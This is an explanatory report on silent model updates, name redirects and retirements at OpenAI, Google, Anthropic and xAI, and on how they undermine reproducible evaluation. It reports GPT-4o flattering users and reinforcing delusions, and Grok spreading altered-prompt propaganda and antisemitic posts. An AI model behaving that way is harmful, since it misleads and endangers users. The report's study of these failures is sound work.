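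Users may have been forming unusual attachments to GPT-4o well before either version. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or about emotional attachment to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. The researchers calculate that their monitoring method could have detected the rise by October 2024. Forum posts reflect what people chose to write about and don't measure the model's behaviour directly, and Reddit users are not typical of ChatGPT's users. But a test before each release could easily miss a change in usage that builds up over months.

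### OpenAI's promises and its later practice

OpenAI admitted that it had also handled disclosure badly. It had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it did not announce it proactively, and the release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce future changes to ChatGPT's models whether or not they seemed subtle, and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates as it already did for major launches. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good, and let volunteers try some models before release.

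OpenAI broke the promise on disclosure within about a month. On 6 June 2025, it announced in its model release notes that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, which it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. The notes contain no entry for the deployment itself, so the rollback notice was their first mention of the update. Automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags", but OpenAI did not explain what the flags were for.

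In August 2025 a researcher studying reactions to the launch of GPT-5 faced the same problem. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) states that OpenAI frequently changed GPT-5's system prompts and parameters without publicly documenting the changes. Posts collected over several weeks would have been reactions to different versions, so the researcher used only posts from the first 48 hours. In September OpenAI began to send some GPT-4o conversations to other models.

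A clearer lapse involved the reasoning model GPT-5.2 Thinking. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time at the Standard and Light settings, and by mistake at the Extended setting too. It shortened Standard again on 3 February. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February and reported all of these changes in a single release-notes entry with that date. Anyone who benchmarked the model at Extended during those 25 days tested it with less thinking time than that setting normally provides.

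OpenAI left a change of tone unexplained in April 2025, but it now gives better notice of such changes. In January 2026 it announced an edit to the system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. In March it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would end fewer answers with teasers, and it quoted examples that testers can check for, such as "You'll never believe…".

OpenAI has mostly not kept its promise to explain limitations. The notice for a voice update in June 2025 did list limitations, including occasional drops in audio quality and sounds resembling adverts or background music. But from May 2025 to August 2026, no entry for an incremental update to a text model in ChatGPT described a known weakness in the new answers. More recent notices follow the same pattern. On 16 October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced faster responses from GPT-6 Pro, better use of tools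 and several agents working in parallel. They did not mention any drawback or explain how the model had become faster.

Outsiders can't easily check the promises about testing. OpenAI does now seem to measure sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for its thinking model, where lower is better. The figures probably come from OpenAI. The page gives no date for the GPT-4o version, so readers can't tell which of the many versions was the baseline. The scores also don't show whether a bad result would stop OpenAI from launching a version that users liked. The commercial pressure remains. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to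 a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Measuring sycophancy from outside

The April update was fully in place for only about three days, so independent testers would have had to work quickly to compare it with the March version, and they would have needed scores for that version too. They can no longer run the comparison. In March 2025 OpenAI said that it planned to release that month's version as a dated model in the API "in the coming weeks". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that OpenAI released no dated version of GPT-4o after the November 2024 snapshot. OpenAI also removed the alias chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026.

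The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how Reddit users compared answers from different releases, or presented their own ideas as someone else's to see whether the praise disappeared. The methods are sensible, but the results varied, and one commenter even described the April release of GPT-4o as objective.

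Comparisons across many models can't isolate the effect of one update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured the sycophancy of a range of models and plotted it against their release dates. Every model gave more considerations in favour of the user's view than against it. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the trend is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.136). So there is little sign that the industry fixed the problem after April 2025, even if particular models improved.

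The result of such a test also depends on what the tester counts as sycophancy. *Syco-bench* measures how much a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts towards the user's position, favours ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. Models differed substantially on each measure, but their scores on one only weakly predicted their scores on the others. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) counts praise separately from agreement and emotional validation. When two of its authors sorted 1,909 sentences into three kinds of praise or none, their agreement was 0.624 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An update could therefore reduce one kind of sycophancy but not another, and a single score might not show this.

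Even a real fall in the score isn't necessarily an improvement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models which defer less to users also tend to revise their answers less when given good information. Training against sycophancy could therefore produce a model that is just less responsive to correction, so a tester should also check whether the new version still revises its answers when the user is right.

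## A dated Gemini version that was redirected, and providers' rules on versions

ChatGPT users could not choose a particular version of GPT-4o, but developers using Google's Gemini API seemed able to choose a version of Gemini, because many of the model names contained a date. On 4 April 2025, Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, a paid preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 6 May, it released a newer preview, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, and redirected the older name to it. Software that requested the March model kept running without an error but received responses from the May model.

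### Three models under one date

The name moved again in June, as Google's changelog for the Gemini API shows:

| Period in 2025 | Model answering to gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 April to 6 May | The March preview | 32 |
| 6 May to 26 June | The May preview | 51 |
| 26 June to 2 December | gemini-2.5-pro, the stable release | 159 |

The last row assumes that Google kept to the shutdown date it announced in November. If so, the name was in service for 242 days, and requests to it went to the model it was named after for about 13% of that time.

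Google recorded the first redirect in its changelog the day it happened and mentioned it in the blog post that introduced the new model. *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, quotes the post's statement that the old name now pointed to the new version, "so no action is required to use the improved model". Developers who had deliberately chosen the March version learned of the switch that day at the earliest. Users of the Gemini app got no sign of the update, according to 9to5Google (2025).

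So the redirect was a silent update in the app but not, strictly speaking, in the API. Many developers called it silent anyway, probably because they had taken the date in the model's name as a promise that the version wouldn't change. Google's earlier practice supported that reading. In November 2024 it had switched the plain name gemini-1.5-flash to the numbered version gemini-1.5-flash-002 and called the plain name an alias. Anyone who followed that change would have expected Google to redirect only plain names.

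In March 2025, Google's documentation described its experimental models as unsuitable for production and said Google could swap one for another without prior notice. One can argue from this that people who build on an early release accept that it may change, although the rule on swapping referred to experimental models, and Google had launched the paid preview separately from the free experimental version. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long forum thread about the redirect, the developer who led the discussion wanted Google to state whether dated names were permanent and when it might redirect or remove them. Participants were still waiting for an official answer weeks later.

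### How developers traced the March model

While they waited, developers looked for the old model and found that the free experimental version, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, still seemed to be the original. On 7 May, one developer checked the modelVersion field in the API's responses and found the experimental March name there. The thread's lead developer got the same result. The original model was therefore still available under the free name but not the paid one, even though Google had reserved the right to swap the free version without notice.

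This route soon closed when Logan Kilpatrick, who had moved from OpenAI to Google, announced a "temporary pause" in free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro because of high demand. The lead developer suspected that people looking for the March model had caused some of that demand. This is possible, but nobody in the thread had usage figures.

The developers then turned to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, which offered the same model names. Its responses also identified the model, but the dispute was about such labels, so the developers ran their own test. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed (a number that makes random choices repeatable), and compared the text, log probabilities and token counts returned under different model names. The March preview's results were identical to the March experimental version's and completely different from the May preview's. The developers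 concluded that Vertex AI was still serving the March model under its own name.

Hosted models often vary even at temperature zero, but the two names that should have given matching answers did, so random variation was evidently small and can't explain the difference between March and May. The test showed that two names on Vertex AI led to one model and a third name led to another. But nobody compared the results with answers saved before 6 May, so the developers had to rely on the first model's label and their memory of how it behaved to identify it as the model from early April.

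If they were right, requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 reached different models through the Gemini API and Vertex AI. By contrast, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* had described Claude models with the same snapshot date as identical on all platforms.

Developers disagreed about whether the May model was worse. Google had advertised better programming and function calling, and one forum user thought the new model was superb at building and editing small applications. Another reported that many of their company's internal evaluations now failed. Others had to rewrite their system prompts. Old results had therefore become unreliable, probably too low for some programming tasks and too high for some work with long texts.

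The most specific complaint about long texts concerned a public benchmark of how well models recall long stories. The March model had scored 90% on texts of 120,000 tokens. After the redirect, the lead developer saw that the benchmark's chart gave the March preview almost the same scores as the May preview, and the experimental March version much higher ones. The developer took the low scores to be the May model's, published under the March name. That would be correct if the benchmark's makers tested the March preview after 6 May, but if they tested it earlier, the two March versions must have differed for some other reason. The developer gave no date for the test, so the chart can't show which explanation is right.

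### Later redirects

Google gave more warning before the next redirect, announcing on 5 June 2025 that the 05-06 name would point to the stable gemini-2.5-pro from 26 June, but its communication was still confusing. An email told customers that 05-06 would be discontinued on 19 June, and a customer using the 03-25 name asked in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* whether that name would be discontinued too. Another user had to explain that the March model had disappeared from the Gemini API weeks earlier.

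Someone else noticed the June redirect just by reading the model's answers. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that 05-06 had become less detailed and less accurate, and now wrote like the stable version. A reply confirmed that Google had redirected the name.

Google gave shorter notice in 2026. On 26 February it announced that gemini-3-pro-preview would shut down on 9 March, 11 days later, although its rules promise at least two weeks for preview models. A customer pointed this out under Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* and asked for a delay until 12 March, but Google kept to its date. The replacement had come out on 19 February, so customers had 18 days in which they could, in principle, run the two models side by side. Some reported that the new model timed out or was constantly unavailable. Others could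 use it but preferred the old one for fiction or Japanese.

In the same thread, someone apparently on Google's staff told a customer that requests to the old name would return an error after 9 March. According to the changelog, Google instead redirected the name to gemini-3.1-pro-preview.

A redirect may be better than an error for an ordinary application, since the service stays up, but it is worse for a tester. The redirected test runs to the end and produces a believable score for the wrong model, whereas an error would have stopped the test and shown that the model was no longer available. A scheduled safety test could go on like this for months, and the only warning might be a field in the response that the tester did not save.

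Later in the year, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* what would happen to a preview name written into a client's system once Google retired the model. The reply was that requests using the name would fail, and that only an alias would redirect. Yet on 8 October 2026 Google deprecated two stable models and began routing their requests to newer ones, from gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash and from gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash.

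Gemini 3.7 Flash had been on general release for 56 days, and the changelog has no earlier warning for either model. Google had recommended stable names for most production applications. It had also presented 3.6 Flash as a response to complaints that 3.5 Flash was too wordy. Any measurements of the length or cost of 3.5 Flash's answers therefore stopped applying to that name on 8 October.

### The written rules

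The main rules are in OpenAI's list of deprecations, OpenAI's *API Overview*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's page on versioning and Google's list of models. In the second half of 2026 they compared as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names described as fixed | Snapshots, many of them dated | Every model identifier, dated or not | Stable names, which "usually don't change" |
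| Names that may move | Aliases such as chat-latest | Short aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | "Latest" names, after two weeks' notice by email; some preview and stable names in practice |
| Minimum notice of retirement | Six months for general models; three for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | Two weeks for previews; none given for stable models in the list of models |
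| Requests after retirement | Refused | Fail with an error | Fail with an error or go to a newer model |
| What goes in the changelog | Backwards-compatible and breaking changes to the API | Retirements go on the deprecations page; no promise to list infrastructure updates | "Updates to the Gemini API", not defined further |
| Model named in the response | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the promise of stability include the serving stack? | Not specified | No, it excludes the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic | Not specified |

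OpenAI's rule on changelogs is narrower than it looks, because its examples of backwards-compatible changes, which include new web addresses, new optional parameters and a different order of items in a response, affect whether a customer's software can read the output, not what the model writes. For changes in what the model writes, OpenAI advises customers to use a fixed version and run their own evaluations. In practice, OpenAI also records some changes of other kinds, such as the September 2026 fix for image understanding. But neither OpenAI nor the other two providers commits in these rules to recording every change that could affect answers.

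The model name in a response is useful evidence of a redirect, but it doesn't identify the serving stack, the filters or the default settings. OpenAI also sends a header called openai-version, which a tester could easily mistake for the model's version. It gives the version of the API, currently 2020-10-01.

The providers' pages are also not a reliable record of what they told customers in the past. In December 2026, Anthropic's list of past deprecations recommended Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Claude 2, which it had retired in July 2025, long before Opus 4.8 existed. The advice is sensible for a customer today, but Anthropic can't have given it at the time. Anyone who needs to show what a provider had disclosed on a given date should keep a copy of the page from that date.

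Some developers don't believe the promises. In *Model comparison pages*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer called the company's statement that snapshots stay consistent "a blatant mistruth" and alleged nearly two years of stealth changes to versioned models. Such complaints are hard to assess without repeated measurements, which independent monitors have since made for many fixed model names.

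The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what AI developers disclose, gave separate points for a versioning protocol, a change log and a deprecation policy in its first edition in 2023. In the December 2025 edition, companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The total also covers disclosure about training data, computing power and much else, so it is only a rough guide to how openly companies report updates.

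### What retirement does to an assessment

When a provider retires a closed model, earlier assessments of it may still be correct, but outsiders can no longer check them. Researchers faced this problem in March 2023, when OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, its model for writing code (not the later coding assistant of the same name). Narayanan and Kapoor objected that about a hundred papers had relied on Codex and that nobody outside the company could reproduce them once it was withdrawn. After protests, OpenAI said researchers could apply for continued access.

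Narayanan and Kapoor could later test GPT-4 on composite numbers only because OpenAI was still serving the March snapshot. Without it, they could have criticised the earlier test for using only primes, but they could not have shown how the choice of numbers affected the results.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li suspected a silent change behind Claude Sonnet 4. Many more runs might have shown whether they were right, but Anthropic retired the model on 15 June 2026. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's cloud set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a version can remain available there for a while after it leaves Anthropic's API. Testing it there helps only if the different serving stack doesn't affect the result.

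In October 2026 someone asked on OpenAI's developer forum for archived outputs, logs and benchmark data from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, one of the four versions in the 2023 drift study. A month later the request had no replies. With saved outputs, a later researcher can score old answers again, for example after removing stray quotation marks from code, but can't find out how the model would have answered a different question.

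Several widely used models reached or approached retirement within two weeks at the end of 2026:

- 30 November: Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose snapshot dated from September 2025.
- 1 December: OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown of gpt-image-1-mini, gpt-image-1.5 and the alias chatgpt-image-latest.
- 11 December: OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-5, with its mini, nano and pro versions, and the reasoning models o3 and o3-pro.

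OpenAI was also due to close its evaluation service on 30 November. Customers who kept their tests there had to move them to another tool, Promptfoo, if they wanted to compare GPT-5 with its replacement before OpenAI retired GPT-5.

The GPT-5 models got the full six months' notice, although OpenAI could have explained the shutdown better. In *Clarification needed*, a customer who used gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 could not tell whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after the shutdown. The customer's notice gave 10 December as the date access would end, but OpenAI's list of deprecations gives 11 December and includes both names.

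OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o in stages. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API, as *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026) reported. On 14 October it announced that the API would stop serving the August and November 2024 snapshots on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its rules promise at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Its deprecations list gives no such reason. A developer complained on the forum that the shutdown came "without required notice", and the complaint looks justified under the published rules.

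A test can become impossible for some researchers to repeat even while the model is still running. In September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. Google stressed that it had not deprecated the models, but a research group new to Gemini can no longer use Google's API to check a published result on them.

Providers are also withdrawing controls that testers rely on. Google deprecated the temperature setting and two related sampling controls in July 2026, and Anthropic removed the same three from the October version of its API. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and returns no log probabilities. The developers who investigated Vertex AI in 2025 used both, so nobody could run their test in the same form on Astra.

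Anthropic acknowledges the problem more fully than the other providers. It lists researchers' loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring models, and it has committed to preserving the weights long term. It also hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has set no date. Preserving the weights makes it possible to re-examine a model later, if Anthropic allows it. Repeating an old assessment faithfully would also require the rest of the configuration used in the original test, but Anthropic's summary of its commitment mentions only the weights and unspecified "other measures".

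OpenAI sometimes lets developers arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. This could suit a company whose product depends on one version, but an academic group that wants to rerun a single benchmark may be unable to arrange a separate deal with the sales department.

### Why providers move users on

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. Google similarly restricted Gemini 2.5 to keep enough capacity for existing customers and new applications. Every version on offer needs chips with its weights loaded, however few people use it, so an unpopular version tends to cost more per answer. GPT-4o accounted for only 0.1% of daily traffic when OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT. Anthropic has historically deprecated most models about a year after release, and a study can take that long to get from experiment to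 journal.

OpenAI gives broader reasons for retiring models. In an email about shutdowns in 2026, which a customer posted as *Deprecation notice*, it said it wanted to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. In *What to expect when models change*, OpenAI adds that retiring older models lets it concentrate on the most helpful ones, and admits that even subtle changes can disrupt people's work.

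Developers mostly reply that the recommended replacement doesn't do the same job. One asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there was "a genuine behavioral replacement", and another feared that losing an image model would spoil the look of a game. A higher average score does little to help them, because they need the old behaviour on their own task. Some requests are easier to meet than keeping a model available. A developer asked in 2026 for machine-readable shutdown dates, and OpenAI's API can now supply them, so a test program could automatically check how long remains before its model is shut down.

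In *Feature Request*, the author asked for dated snapshots of the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning. The author wrote that OpenAI could keep its built-in instructions secret, as long as a snapshot's behaviour did not change after researchers had published results on it. Others could then repeat the work until the snapshot's retirement date, and OpenAI would not have to serve it forever.

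Safety is the hardest reason to weigh. A provider has good reason to withdraw an old version quickly if it finds a serious fault, and OpenAI's notice periods allow for that. VentureBeat reported the argument that training on human feedback had made GPT-4o especially prone to flattering users and reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save the model was itself a symptom of this problem. If that is right, leaving GPT-4o open to everyone would have been a mistake, but it would also be one of the models most worth studying. Supervised access for researchers, like the access OpenAI offered for Codex in 2023, would allow that study without keeping the model in a consumer app.

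## Changed answers from unchanged weights: Claude and Grok

Google's redirects put a different model behind an old name, but answers can also change while the name and weights stay the same. In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen", Clinton wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024).

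Between August 2025 and April 2026, six faults and changes outside the weights made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's status notices and two later accounts give these dates:

| What changed | In effect | Models | First explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short requests went to servers meant for long ones | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 9 September |
| A misconfiguration produced stray characters | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 17 September in full |
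| A compiler bug lost likely tokens | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 9 September |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort fell | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | At the time, in the product |
| A bug kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 23 April |
| The system prompt limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 23 April |

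### Three faults in the serving stack

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It aims to give customers the same quality on all three, whether they use its own API, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2025, explains how the company failed to do so that summer.

On 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. Short requests got worse answers there, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers sent many more short ones to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.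 Among the cloud services, the share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

The fault affected users unevenly, which these averages don't show. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the worst-affected users' messages were misrouted.

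An ordinary benchmark would have had little chance of catching the fault in its first weeks. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average score would be expected to fall by at most 0.8 points, even if all of them fail. A test of 500 questions with a pass rate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a drop of that size would be indistinguishable from chance variation. In the worst hour the expected drop could have been as large as 16 points, which a tester would probably have noticed. But because of the sticky routing, a test that ran as one long conversation could have got nearly all of its answers from the wrong server, or none of them.

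On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own API. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English saw a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change. Anthropic later added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

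An attempted repair exposed the compiler bug. Once the weights have produced a probability for every token, Claude's servers use top-p sampling: they keep the most probable tokens until the probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and draw the next token from those. The model is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over many chips, which must coordinate to rank the tokens.

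In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when they should always choose it. The cause was inconsistent rounding. Anthropic's program calculated the probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits because they ran faster that way. For example, if the most probable token had a probability of 0.4125, the 16-bit format would round it to about 0.4121, because near that value it can store only multiples of 1/512. If one step set the cut-off at 0.4125 and another compared the rounded figure with it, the token would fall below the cut-off and be dropped.

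Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it on 25 or 26 August 2025 (its account gives both dates) when it deployed what it believed was a proper fix. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the top tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results.

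Because batch sizes vary with demand, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug's behaviour could also change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints matched the bug. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change for that model too as a precaution.

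Even the final fix could change answers slightly. Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which is slightly less efficient, and noted that this could change which tokens near the threshold are included. It suggested that in rare cases users might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting. A researcher who compared Haiku 3.5 in July and October 2025 would have avoided the bug in both months but might still have compared two slightly different sampling methods.

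### Why tests and complaints took weeks to line up

By late August, developers were widely sharing examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some speculated that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly swapped the model. No single cause was apparent from their reports, because each bug had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a routing change made that day.

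Anthropic's own tests didn't reveal the problem either. The company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and releases changes to a small group first. It later admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. These missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still pass the task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find and reproduce examples of the faults.

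Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. That should help catch a routing fault, which a test on a separate copy of the model would miss. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the software engineer Mike Hearn was struck by the apparent absence of a more basic safeguard, unit tests, which automatically check single pieces of code. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results without checking them. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether using three kinds of hardware was worth the downsides for customers.

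Users learned the details in stages. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing fault began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, gave the fault's dates, described it as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, and disclosed the bug in Haiku 3.5. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September and gave the 16% figure only in its full account on 17 September. An earlier notice, mentioned in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), had reported a serving bug that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. This was probably the stray-character fault, since the models and duration match.

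Sonnet 4 results from 5 August to 4 September therefore need rechecking, especially those from the last week. Results from Vertex AI are almost certainly sound. The only real remedy for results from Anthropic's own API on 31 August was to rerun the test while Anthropic still served the model.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 problems came from the harness, not the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces about six weeks of complaints to three changes. These affected Claude Code, the Agent SDK (a kit developers use to build their own agents) and Claude Cowork (an assistant for other office work). The API was unaffected.

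On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and it made users' quotas last longer. A dialog explained the change and users could reverse it, so this wasn't a silent update. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, but many complained that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. It now sets Opus 4.7 to an even higher level, "xhigh", by default.

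A notice in the product doesn't reach everyone who relies on it. In StanAngeloff's *Issue*, a Hacker News thread, one user wrote that they had not known about the change "until the quality of output nosedived", and estimated that they had lost a day's work to it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote in the thread that Anthropic tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf and would ideally have chosen medium from the start.

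The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the session record, so the model has access to its reasons for each edit. The servers also keep a temporary copy (a cache) of the processed text. This makes the next request faster and cheaper, but the cache expires after a while. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, since the cache would have expired anyway.

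Because of a bug, the harness deleted Claude's earlier reasoning again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. Claude went on working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each deletion also changed the text, so the servers couldn't reuse the cached copy, and Anthropic believes this is why some users' quotas ran out unexpectedly fast.

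The bug went undetected through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which rarely happens in a benchmark. Benchmark scores from those two weeks may therefore be correct, but they would have been a poor guide to what users experienced when they resumed work after a long break.

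Anthropic introduced the length limit on 16 April together with Opus 4.7, a rather wordy model. It told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

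The limit and Opus 4.7 came out on the same day, so anyone who evaluated the new model in Claude Code during its first four days did so with the limit in place and had no earlier Opus 4.7 result in the product to compare with. For older models, the three changes overlapped, and at least one was in effect on all but about six of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April.

These changes may not explain everything. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from reading code first towards editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Replying on 6 April to what appears to be the same analysis, Cherny quoted its estimate that thinking depth had fallen by about 67% by late February, which would be before the first of Anthropic's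 three changes.

Part of the apparent fall may be a measurement error. Claude Code had hidden the model's reasoning from users by default since mid-February, and Cherny pointed out that the saved files would lack that reasoning even if the model had reasoned as much as before. But another user in the thread had chosen high effort for every request and still got invented version numbers and package names. Cherny read five of this user's transcripts and confirmed that the effort default had not caused the errors. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns with invented details. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason and had been the default for Opus 4.6 since 9 February. Anthropic's account of 23 April doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

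### Grok's instructions on X

Claude's faults gave its users worse answers. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, became unsafe when its instructions changed, and anybody could see it because Grok answers questions publicly on X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes what went wrong.

In February 2025 users saw from Grok's displayed reasoning that it had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed that an employee had added the instruction, and blamed this on the employee having come from OpenAI and not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

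Early on 14 May somebody altered Grok's instructions again, and for several hours it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not say who had made it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to tighten that process, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the system prompts on GitHub. In the same month Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether this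 was connected to the altered prompt.

xAI did publish the prompts, and in July this let outsiders see a change coming. Over the weekend of 4 July the company told Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge reported the new wording on 7 July. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people's surnames.

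xAI's explanation did not rest on the wording that The Verge had found. Its apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, blamed "deprecated code" that had made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. The code had arrived in an update to software upstream of the bot, late on 7 July. Musk first said that Grok had been too eager to please users, and on 12 July wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, because there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, as Maginative (2025) reports. All of these could have contributed. February and May are clear cases of altered instructions, but July may have involved the weights as well. It also shows the limits of publishing a prompt, since a reader of the prompt alone might not have known about the upstream code.

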